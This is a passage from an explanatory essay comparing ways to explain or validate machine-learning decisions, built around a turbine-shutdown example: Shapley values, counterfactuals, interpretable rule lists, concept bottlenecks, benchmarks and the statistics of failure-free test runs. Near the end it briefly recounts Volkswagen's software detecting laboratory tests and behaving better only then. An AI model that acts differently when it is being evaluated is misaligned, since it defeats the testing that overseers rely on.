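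This makes Shapley values less arbitrary than LIME, but somebody still has to decide what a "normal" reading is. The average for this turbine and the average for every turbine in the training data could give different shares. Computing the values for two readings takes four scores, but 20 readings would take more than a million, so software usually works from a sample. Many programs also treat the inputs as independent, but a failing bearing probably heats up and vibrates at the same time. A hot bearing with normal vibration may therefore hardly occur in the training data, and the network's score for it may mean little.

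### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would have made a difference

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The applicant learns what to aim for, and can object if the bank has the wrong figure for the income. To find such a statement, a computer solves:

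argmin over x′ of max over λ of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the real input, x′ is an altered one and y′ is the score the person wanted. The first term pushes the altered input's score toward y′, and the search raises λ until the two are close enough. The second term keeps the alteration small. The search works much like training a network, except that it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

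The result depends heavily on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much input k usually varies. A change of five degrees counts for little if temperatures often vary by that much. Using the formula also tends to result in changes to only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

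Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures for finding counterfactuals on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. Plain squared distance produced absurd results, including a counterfactual in which a student needed a grade average of minus 1.6. The formula they recommend left earlier grades alone and changed the exam scores. For the black students in the example, it also changed their race, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on it. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

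Returning either reading to normal gives a counterfactual for the turbine. The score would have been 0.20 with normal vibration and 0.40 with normal temperature, both below the threshold of 0.5. Suppose vibration was 4 mm/s above normal with a median deviation of 0.5, and temperature was 20 °C above normal with a median deviation of 5. Dividing each change by its median deviation gives distances of 8 for vibration and 4 for temperature. Of these two changes, the method would therefore report the temperature change, even though temperature has the smaller Shapley share. A full search would also try readings in between and might find that a change of a few degrees was enough.

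Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may involve something nobody can change. The smallest change may also be impossible in reality. Researchers use almost the same search to fool image classifiers with changes too slight for people to see, and the resulting pictures are unlike any real photograph. A tiny, physically implausible shift in the turbine's readings might likewise bring the score below 0.5, but the crew would learn nothing useful from it.

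### Two answers for the same stop

An operator who uses the Shapley shares to work out what would have prevented the stop will make a mistake. With a normal temperature, the network gives 0.40 and the turbine keeps running, but subtracting the temperature's share of 0.25 from 0.80 leaves 0.55, which suggests that the turbine would still have stopped. The shares divide the rise in the score from 0.10 to 0.80 among the inputs, averaging each input's effect over different orders of changing them. They do not depend on the threshold for stopping the turbine, but the counterfactual does, because it shows what would have prevented the stop.

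| Threshold | Normal vibration only (0.20) | Normal temperature only (0.40) | What would have prevented the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Runs | Runs | Either change |
| 0.3 | Runs | Stops | Normal vibration |
| 0.15 | Stops | Stops | Only both changes together |

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that is causal, meaning changing the whole set changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning changing only part of it does not. In one of the paper's examples, an input has the largest share of the score, 10 against 6 for each of the other two, but has no effect on the decision because the other two alone take the score past the threshold.

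Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that calculating Shapley shares for the decision itself, counting a stop as 1 and no stop as 0, is not enough to solve this. Their example amounts to comparing a machine that stops if either of two readings is high with one that stops only if both are. When both readings are high, each reading gets a share of one half on both machines. But to prevent the stop, the crew would have had to correct both readings on the first machine and only one on the second.

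The counterfactual is more useful to a shift operator who wants to know what to check before restarting. An engineer comparing how strongly two versions of the network react to vibration would probably prefer the shares. Neither explanation is about the bearing itself, since pointing a fan at the temperature sensor might have kept the turbine running without repairing anything.

### Is an approximation good enough?

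The main objection to post-hoc methods is that they approximate the black box and may not identify the real causes of its output. Only experiments can settle whether they do. Another objection, raised in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), is that whoever provides the explanation can pick the one that suits their aims without anyone noticing, even if that explanation is true.

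This would be easy in the turbine case. In a dispute over the lost output, a supplier that wanted to blame the power station's cooling could truthfully report that a normal temperature would have prevented the stop. If it preferred to blame the way the manufacturer had mounted the vibration sensor, it could truthfully report that a normal vibration reading would have prevented it. A contract could limit this freedom by specifying the method, the definition of normal readings and the distance measure in advance, and by requiring the supplier to report every irreducible counterfactual.

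Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgments. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. On this view, a doctor who can predict how a system's output will change with its inputs understands something about what causes the output, and can better judge how much weight to give it. Hatherley and colleagues do not expect one technique to solve the problem, and would combine post-hoc explanations with information about how a company designed and tested the system.

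The comparison with human experts seems the weaker of the two analogies, because a colleague can question a doctor further and hold her responsible for the answer. The comparison with idealised models is better, but scientists usually have some idea where an idealisation fails. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that researchers can gain scientific understanding from approximate explanations, provided that they acknowledge the limits of those explanations and test them against evidence. Oh's defence covers scientific models that are open to inspection and excludes proprietary ones, so it gives little support to a supplier that delivers a sealed network.

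Counterfactuals are easier to test than Shapley values. To check a counterfactual, an auditor enters the altered readings and sees whether the score falls below 0.5. The auditor cannot observe a Shapley share of 0.45 in a single run and would have to recalculate it using the same definition of normal. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues, however, that such tests can at best show that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that inspectors would usually do better to test the decisions directly.

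### One lasting theory of the black box

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches each produce a one-off explanation, so the next person to ask has to start again. Different methods can also give incompatible descriptions of the same model. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, February 2026) proposes keeping one auditable account of a model throughout its life cycle and adding to it as people observe more of the model's behaviour.

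The idea comes from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. It holds that a scientific theory must fit everything people have observed but need not be true of what they cannot observe. Müller and colleagues apply the same standard to a theory of a black box, which has five components.

| Component | What it is | What it might be for the turbine |
|---|---|---|
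| Observation base | A growing record of inputs, outputs and other measurements of the model's behaviour | Readings, decisions and LIME scores |
| Hypothesis class | The kind of readable model that the theory may use | Rules that set upper and lower limits on readings |
| Algorithmic components | Procedures for building the surrogate and updating it | A program that writes and revises the rules |
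| Adequate surrogate | The current model, which agrees with every record | The rules as they stand today |
| Documentation | Whatever a third party needs to audit, use and maintain the theory | A handbook for the safety certifier |

The surrogate must match every recorded observation. If it fails to match even one, it is inadequate, and someone must update it by the documented procedure. This rule is stricter than usual, since ordinary surrogates may be wrong about some of the data, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on unrecorded inputs. People query the surrogate through what Müller and colleagues call interfaces. One interface might return the rule behind a particular stop, and another might return the nearest rule with a different outcome. Because they all use the same surrogate, the operator and the accident investigator should not receive contradictory accounts.

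To show that this could work, Müller and colleagues wrote an algorithm called the Constructive Box Theoriser, or CoBoT. For each observation, it uses LIME to select up to three inputs that counted most towards the decision. It then groups observations with the same selected inputs, and those inputs form a subspace. Within each subspace, it draws boxes, which are ranges of values that all lead to the same decision. A box for the turbine might cover vibration from 6.5 to 8 mm/s and temperature from 78 to 90 °C, where the decision is to stop.

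A new observation triggers an update in any of these cases:

- If LIME selects a combination of inputs that has not come up before, CoBoT creates a new subspace with one box around the observation.
- If the observation lies outside every box in its subspace, CoBoT tries to stretch a box with the same decision to include it. If that would cause a conflict, it draws a new box.
- If the observation falls inside a box with a different decision, CoBoT dissolves the box and redistributes its contents, merging them into other boxes where it can.

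When two observations have identical values for the selected inputs but led to different decisions, CoBoT allows one more input per rule and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored observations. It keeps a record of the earlier version and the conflict. If all the important inputs together still cannot distinguish the two observations, the people who maintain the theory have to change what they record.

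Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on a network that sorts abalone, a type of sea snail, into three classes from seven measurements. CoBoT processed 4,177 observations, of which 187 (4.5%) triggered updates. The final surrogate had 20 boxes in 16 subspaces, and no rule used more than three inputs. An auditor could read 20 such rules in well under an hour. The surrogate matches the records perfectly because CoBoT revises it until it does. The small number of boxes and the low rate of updates are therefore better evidence that the method can summarise a network.

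The trial covered one small task with tabular data, and the network's validation accuracy was only 0.64. That low accuracy is not a fault in the surrogate, which is supposed to reproduce the network's errors, but the trial does not show how many boxes a more capable network would need. The turbine seldom stops, so the rules about stopping would be based on very few observations unless the manufacturer also ran the network on simulated readings.

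The method is also subject to the uncertainty of LIME, whose scores determine which subspace an observation belongs to. In the trial, LIME computed each score from 5,000 altered copies of the input, and another random sample might have put some observations in different subspaces. Adding an observation requires a working copy of the network, because LIME has to run the altered copies through it, and the whole theory assumes that the network does not change.

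Müller and colleagues do not claim that the surrogate reveals the network's real reasoning. Several surrogates could match every record but follow different logic, and recording more measurements, such as LIME scores, only reduces the number of candidates. An auditor could confirm that the 20 rules agree with all 4,177 decisions without learning whether the network uses anything like them.

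## The case for using only models that people can read

An auditor who has the 20 rules from the abalone trial still does not know how the network sorts snails, because the rules only describe the network. If the rules were the model itself, the auditor would know. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She writes that the meaning of "interpretable" differs between fields, but that it usually means the designers have restricted the model's form, for example to a handful of inputs.

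### If the explanation always agreed

If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, the owner could throw away the black box and use the explanation instead. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it cannot tell which ones those are.

An explanation can also be wrong even when it matches the model's outputs. In Rudin's example, ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race, and that COMPAS may use them in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model could represent. If so, the explanation "you scored high because you are black" would predict many scores correctly but would not describe how COMPAS produced them.

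This argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole black box. It is weaker against a counterfactual, because an auditor can check a counterfactual directly and it could not replace the network. Rudin's objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change to the inputs may not be the easiest one for the person to make.

She also has practical objections to black boxes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves without knowing how much weight to give it. The turbine crew would have the same trouble if they knew that a technician had replaced the bearing last week, because they couldn't tell how far that should lower a score of 0.53.

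### Rules, points and curves

A rule list is a set of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin gives one with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that the first rule counts against men, and can object to it.

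The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by solving:

min over f in F of [ share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ · size(f) ]

F is the set of possible rule lists, size(f) is the number of rules in list f, and λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Older programs add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. CORELS proves that no list in F scores better than the one it returns, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

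A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin describes one that predicts rearrest from five yes-or-no items. Four of them add one point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of rearrest, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. Doctors have long drawn up such systems by hand.

An additive model replaces the points with curves, one for each input:

s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

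β₀ is a starting value, and fᵢ(xᵢ) is the height of input i's curve at the current reading. On the night of the first stop, the sum might start at −3.00, with 1.92 from the vibration curve at 6.8 mm/s and 1.20 from the temperature curve at 81 °C. That gives 0.12, which the second formula turns into a risk of 0.53. Temperature contributes 1.20 whatever the vibration is, so nobody has to average over different orders, as with Shapley values.

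The same property is a weakness when readings reinforce each other. Suppose an additive model matched the network whenever at most one reading was high. For the later stop, when both were high, it would give 0.60, but the network gave 0.80. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also add a table for selected pairs of inputs, and a table for these two readings would remove this difference.

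### Checking a shutdown by hand

A rule list for the turbine, with invented limits, might look like this.

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If vibration is above 9 mm/s | Stop |
| 2 | Otherwise, if vibration is above 6.5 mm/s and temperature is above 78 °C | Stop |
| 3 | Otherwise, if temperature has risen by more than 10 °C in ten minutes | Stop |
| 4 | Otherwise | Keep running |

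The log shows the auditor readings of 6.8 mm/s and 81 °C. Rule 1 does not apply, because 6.8 is below 9. Rule 2 does, because both readings are above its limits, so the turbine should have stopped. If it had kept running, the auditor would know that the software in the control cabinet was not following the list in the handbook.

The list also shows that vibration exceeded its limit by only 0.3 mm/s. If a loose sensor had added 0.5 mm/s, a correct reading would have been 6.3 mm/s and rule 2 would not have applied. The auditor would then check the previous ten minutes of temperatures to see whether rule 3 would have stopped the turbine anyway.

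To establish that 78 °C is the right limit, the manufacturer would still have to show how many past cases met the conditions of rule 2 and how many of those bearings went on to fail. But the auditor at least knows which number to question, and a crew that has just fitted a new bearing can judge whether the rule makes sense for that bearing.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one among them

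Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they predict less accurately, a myth when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method did. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but she had not found one when she wrote.

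Her theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model that is almost as good as the best:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in the class F, and θ is how much extra error people will accept. Suppose the best model for the turbine is wrong on 8% of past cases, and the manufacturer would accept 9%. The set then contains every model in F with an error of up to 9%. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

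The Rashomon set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same readings only sometimes precede a failure. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, so analysts turn to simpler classes of model, where a larger fraction of the models are about equally good. Simple functions can also closely imitate many complicated ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler accurate model exists. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to look for a short rule list, but may not find one.

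A surrogate is harder to keep short than a model trained from scratch because it has to match one particular model, whereas a model trained on real failures only has to perform as well as other models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that imitating an already chosen black box generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

When the Rashomon set is large, one good rule list might rely mainly on vibration and another mainly on temperature, and both would fit the data about equally well. Rudin considers this an advantage, because engineers can pick the list that makes most sense to them. But it also means that a rule that faithfully explains the stop may reveal little about what damages bearings.

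### Readable models in recent benchmarks

The comparisons below all use tabular data, in which each case is a row of named values. They test EBMs against boosted trees and pretrained networks. Boosted trees are large collections of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Pretrained networks have already been trained on many other tables.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested six methods on 24 real datasets from fields such as credit, marketing and health. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods on a single health survey and set a margin in advance, so that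 differences below 0.005 would count as unimportant. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a running leaderboard on 51 datasets selected from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a method's rating depends on how often it beats the others. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the October 2026 standings in *TabAbax*.

| Comparison | EBM | Boosted trees | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
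| Krishnamoorthy, 24 datasets (AUC) | 0.9080 | 0.9094 (LightGBM) | – |
| Heart-disease survey | 0.8430 | 0.8439 (CatBoost) | 0.8440 (TabICL) |
| TabArena, 51 datasets (Elo) | 1,254 | 1,411 (LightGBM) | 1,859 (TabPFN-3.5) |

The first two rows support Rudin, since the differences are too small to matter for most purposes. In the third row, the Elo ratings imply that LightGBM would beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 would beat it on about 97%. Elo does not measure the size of a win, but the same standings also include an estimate of how much each method's error would fall if one could switch to the best method for each dataset. The error would fall by 21% for the EBM, 17% for LightGBM and 8% for TabPFN-3.5. If an EBM misjudged 100 bearings in 1,000, a 21% reduction would leave 79 mistakes.

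EBMs nearly match boosted trees, their main rivals in 2018, but the newest pretrained networks are clearly better on many tabular datasets. Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems no longer holds in general, though it fits the heart-disease survey. Average results cannot show which model is best for one turbine. The turbine's network also has to work on a machine and in a year that the training data did not cover. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's own pretrained model still trailed carefully tuned ordinary neural networks on tests of that kind.

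Very short models lose somewhat more. In Krishnamoorthy's test, the three most compact methods had AUCs of 0.898 to 0.900, about 0.01 below the leaders. The choice of readable method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. EBMs came first, by a clear margin in predicting quantities and a slight one in sorting cases into two classes. A program that searches for the best small decision tree produced smaller trees than the standard method at similar accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train.

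That burden falls on the developer, and a readable model can run much faster. On the heart-disease survey, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This rule seems easier to enforce, and the manufacturer could write it into the purchase contract without waiting for a regulator. The supplier may resist, because customers who could copy a list of three rules would not pay for each prediction.

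### Images, raw signals and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on meaningful inputs. A rule about a single pixel would be useless, and she accepts that the choice of method matters for pixels and sound files. In 2025 she acknowledged that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. Problems in these fields have little noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. The Rashomon argument therefore gives much less reason to expect an equally good simple model.

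Whether a readable model would suit the turbine depends on the data its network receives. If the network receives one vibration figure in mm/s, a rule list could realistically perform as well. If it receives the raw signal, with thousands of values a second, engineers would first have to convert the signal into named quantities, such as the strength of vibration at the frequency that a cracked ring produces. A readable model could not use any warning sign that the conversion removes.

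One alternative is to build a readable step into the network. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. People can look at the matching parts and judge whether they look alike, but the network computes the similarity through layers nobody can read.

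### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, and then uses only those concepts to predict the outcome. For the turbine, one part of the network might convert the raw signal into scores for "cracked ring", "poor lubrication" and "misaligned shaft", and a short formula would calculate the risk from those scores. An engineer who knows that the lubrication is fine could correct that score and see the risk change.

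The chosen concepts limit how accurate the model can be. If bearings also fail for a reason that nobody named, a model that uses the concepts only as named cannot account for it. Yet *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that these models sometimes exceed the best accuracy that their concepts should allow. The cause is leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information. A lubrication score of 0.71 might signal a hot bearing and 0.74 a cool one, though both mean "probably poor lubrication" to the engineer. Correcting the score then deletes the hidden signal and can make the prediction worse.

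*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures the leakage of concept i as:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [ I(cᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ*, y) ] / H(y))

I(cᵢ, y) is the information that the predicted concept carries about the outcome y, I(cᵢ*, y) is the information in the concept's true value, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. A score of zero means no leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.10 for a version with richer concepts and 0.11 for one that treats concepts as probabilities, each from a single training run. A fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. Those concepts explain almost nothing about its predictions, so a buyer who asked only for a low leakage score could end up with the worst model for an audit.

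A more direct test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), this raised accuracy for three designs but sharply lowered it for a fourth, which had evidently relied on something other than the concepts' meaning. The manufacturer could run the same test on bearings that engineers have taken apart and inspected.

On tabular data, models that people can read can be nearly as accurate as those they can't. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network whose internal features people can interpret, and tests it on seven datasets using F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. It matched or beat an ordinary neural network on six of them. It scored higher than XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on one dataset and lower on the other six, by 0.004 to 0.064. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*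 (2026) changes the last step of a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original. With this method, the turbine crew could see which past bearings counted most towards the stop, but not why the network treated those bearings as similar to theirs.

### Readable in form only

A model can have a simple form and still use inputs that nobody understands. One of Krishnamoorthy's methods can multiply two inputs and use the product in its formula. On the night of the stop, vibration times temperature was about 551, which anyone can calculate but no turbine engineer has an intuition for. The method can also subtract one input from another, and the difference between two vibration sensors is a useful sign that one is loose. The sensible remedy is to have engineers approve every input before training,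 and to accept some loss of accuracy if they reject a few. A black box that used the same product would have the same fault, but it would be harder to notice.

A model can also be too large to read. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven things at once, and Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of branching points. On Krishnamoorthy's real datasets, an EBM had on average 2,278 table entries, more than the 1,674 end points of XGBoost's trees, while the compact methods had 133 to 140 parts. The comparison is a little unfair to EBMs, as Krishnamoorthy recognises, because the parts are not equivalent. A reader can understand an EBM's curve at a glance without checking each entry.

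Rudin replies that a large model can still give short reasons. Suppose the turbine had 200 rules, any one of which could stop it. After a stop, the crew would need to see only a rule that applied. But if a bearing failed while the turbine kept running, an investigator would have to confirm that none of the 200 rules applied. A program could check that instantly, but it could not show the certifier whether a rule was missing.

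## The case for testing behaviour instead of asking for reasons

A certifier who wanted to know whether 200 rules had left something out would have to run them on readings from failing bearings and see which failures they missed. The same test works on a network that nobody can read. Supporters of behavioural testing therefore think an auditor should ask how often a system is right, under what conditions, and whether that is still true, and may not need its reasons. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and treats it as a rival to explainable AI in medicine.

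### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London set out an influential version of the argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and trials justify these prescriptions. Relying on plausible theories, by contrast, has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

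London argues that a hospital puts patients at risk if it rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can follow it, unless some other benefit makes up for the missed diagnoses. He doubts that being able to read a model is such a benefit, because associations in data may not be causal. One system linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission, which is easy to understand but doesn't help a doctor decide what to do for the patient.

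He does not want hospitals to take the supplier's word for a system's accuracy. Regulators would approve each system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition, after tests on several datasets and a trial against current practice. Developers would look for the limits beyond which the system is no longer accurate, and checks would continue after installation. For the turbine, approval might cover one type of bearing and one range of speeds. It might also require a trial year in which the network's scores are logged but the old fixed vibration limit still controls the machine.

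Regulators already accept black-box models in medicine. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration use them.

London's argument applies less well to the turbine than to medicine. He limits it to fields where people know little about the causes, and contrasts these with structural engineering, where experts can explain their decisions. Engineers know a good deal about why bearings fail, so the manufacturer can reasonably ask whether the network's warnings agree with that knowledge.

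### Interpretability as a means to something else

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Interpretability is only one possible way to achieve those aims, and people who describe opacity as the problem overlook the others. A lender worried about discrimination can compare the model's errors for women and men. A manufacturer worried about loose sensors can loosen one and see whether the score changes. Both tests address the worry more directly than a chart of Shapley values would. Some purposes have no such test, though. A person who wants to contest a decision, for example, needs to know what it was based on.

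Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods of explaining AI decisions about individual patients are unlikely to create trust, make the decisions transparent or reduce bias, which are the usual hopes for explanations in health care. They advise against requiring explainability and recommend thorough validation instead, including tests on data from outside the developers' own sources.

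Their warning is about the explanation methods available in 2021 and their use at the bedside. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk, Ghassemi thinks explanations can help auditors find a system's flaws and biases. Doctors instead need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because its training data included few patients like theirs. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend a larger role for explanations. They think explanations help people keep control of a system in a way that clinical validation alone cannot ensure.

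### Are human reasons any clearer?

John Zerilli and three colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. Judges and loan officers can give reasons, but they have often made these up afterwards without realising it, and nobody asks for a record of what happened in their brains. A reason can also persuade people without informing them. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

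On this view, the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. For sensitive decisions, such as parole, Zerilli and colleagues want regular performance checks as well as certification, while certification alone may be enough for a program that recommends films. They also support a right to explanation, provided it covers only the kind of reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted most, and post-hoc methods can supply these. Their argument therefore weakens the case for requiring access to a network's inner workings more than the case for requiring reasons.

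Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for AI. Their first argument is that some failures make sense only to someone who knows the design. When a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people, the stabilising software had relied heavily on one sensor, which was faulty. Engineers needed to correct this reliance, but an explanation that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down leaves it out. Their second argument is that people bear more responsibility for how software works than for how brains work, because they can choose the design of software.

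Their second argument is that a network may rely on combinations of inputs that match no human idea. In their example, an image classifier multiplies the seventh power of one pixel's value by functions of three others. Any everyday explanation of its output may then be false.

The Boeing case is weaker evidence against behavioural testing than it seems, because testers could have fed the software one false reading and watched what it did. But knowing the design helps testers decide what to test, and they would be much more likely to try a false reading if they knew that the software relied on one sensor.

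In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill focuses on the mistakes that hidden processes can produce. He argues that people's hidden reasoning is fairly predictable because human brains evolved slowly and work in much the same way. AI systems change fast and learn from very different data, and they may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill would distrust humans who varied as much, so he denies applying a double standard. His point justifies closer scrutiny of AI, but that could mean more tests as well as more explanations.

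### Trusting an expert one cannot follow

Both sides of this debate compare AI with ordinary people, who can usually explain themselves to one another. Ross (2022) thinks specialists are a better comparison in *AI and the expert*. A patient would need years of training to follow a specialist's reasoning, but can still sensibly rely on the diagnosis because licensing boards and similar institutions verify that doctors are competent. If people want transparency mainly so that they know what to trust, institutions that verify AI systems might serve the same purpose.

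Ross does not give black boxes a general licence. Her conditions for using one where much is at stake, which she adapts from the philosopher John Hardwig, are strict:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale.
- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the black box adequately in the time available.

The turbine's network would fail the second condition if a short rule list predicted bearing failures equally well.

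The comparison with specialists has a weak point. Other doctors can follow a doctor's reasoning and help decide who gets a licence. Nobody can follow the network's reasoning, so its licence would have to depend almost entirely on its record.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, they look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

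(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 cases. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 clean trials. Each failure they see raises the number of trials they need.

| Failures seen | Failure rate is below about | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 100,000 |
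|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance, because if they carry on until the figure looks good, they can no longer claim 95% confidence.

The turbine's network can make two kinds of error, missing a failing bearing or stopping a healthy machine, and each needs its own trials. Failing bearings are scarce, which limits the trials for the first kind. A supplier whose network caught all 60 failures in its test recordings has shown only that the network misses fewer than about 5% of failures.

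There is plenty of healthy running to test on, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent. A network that scores the bearing every second produces more than 31 million scores a year, and each is almost the same as the one before. If conditions change noticeably only from day to day, a year of running amounts to 365 independent trials. Even if none of them produces a false stop, the true rate could still be as high as three a year. A fleet of 100 turbines would need more than eight years to produce 300,000 independent trials.

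The formula also depends on the tests resembling real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory tests because the software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. Measurements on the road revealed the cheating, so the remedy was a better behavioural test. A simulator could give the turbine manufacturer 300,000 trials in an afternoon, but the result would be reliable only insofar as the simulated bearings behaved like real ones.

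The third assumption is that the model does not change. If the supplier retrains the network, the count of trials restarts at zero unless someone can show that the old trials still apply. Safety certifiers disagree about whether they can approve a black box on test results alone, even when all three assumptions hold.

### The average and the single stop

A low failure rate can mislead someone affected by a single decision. Suppose the network makes one decision a day for 10,000 days, and the bearing is failing on ten of them. The network catches all ten but also stops the turbine on 50 healthy days. It is right 99.5% of the time, yet 50 of its 60 stops are mistakes. A crew dealing with a stop at 02:14 needs the second figure, and even that gives only the odds that this stop was justified.

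The crew can settle the matter by opening the bearing, but decisions about people often can't be checked so directly. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

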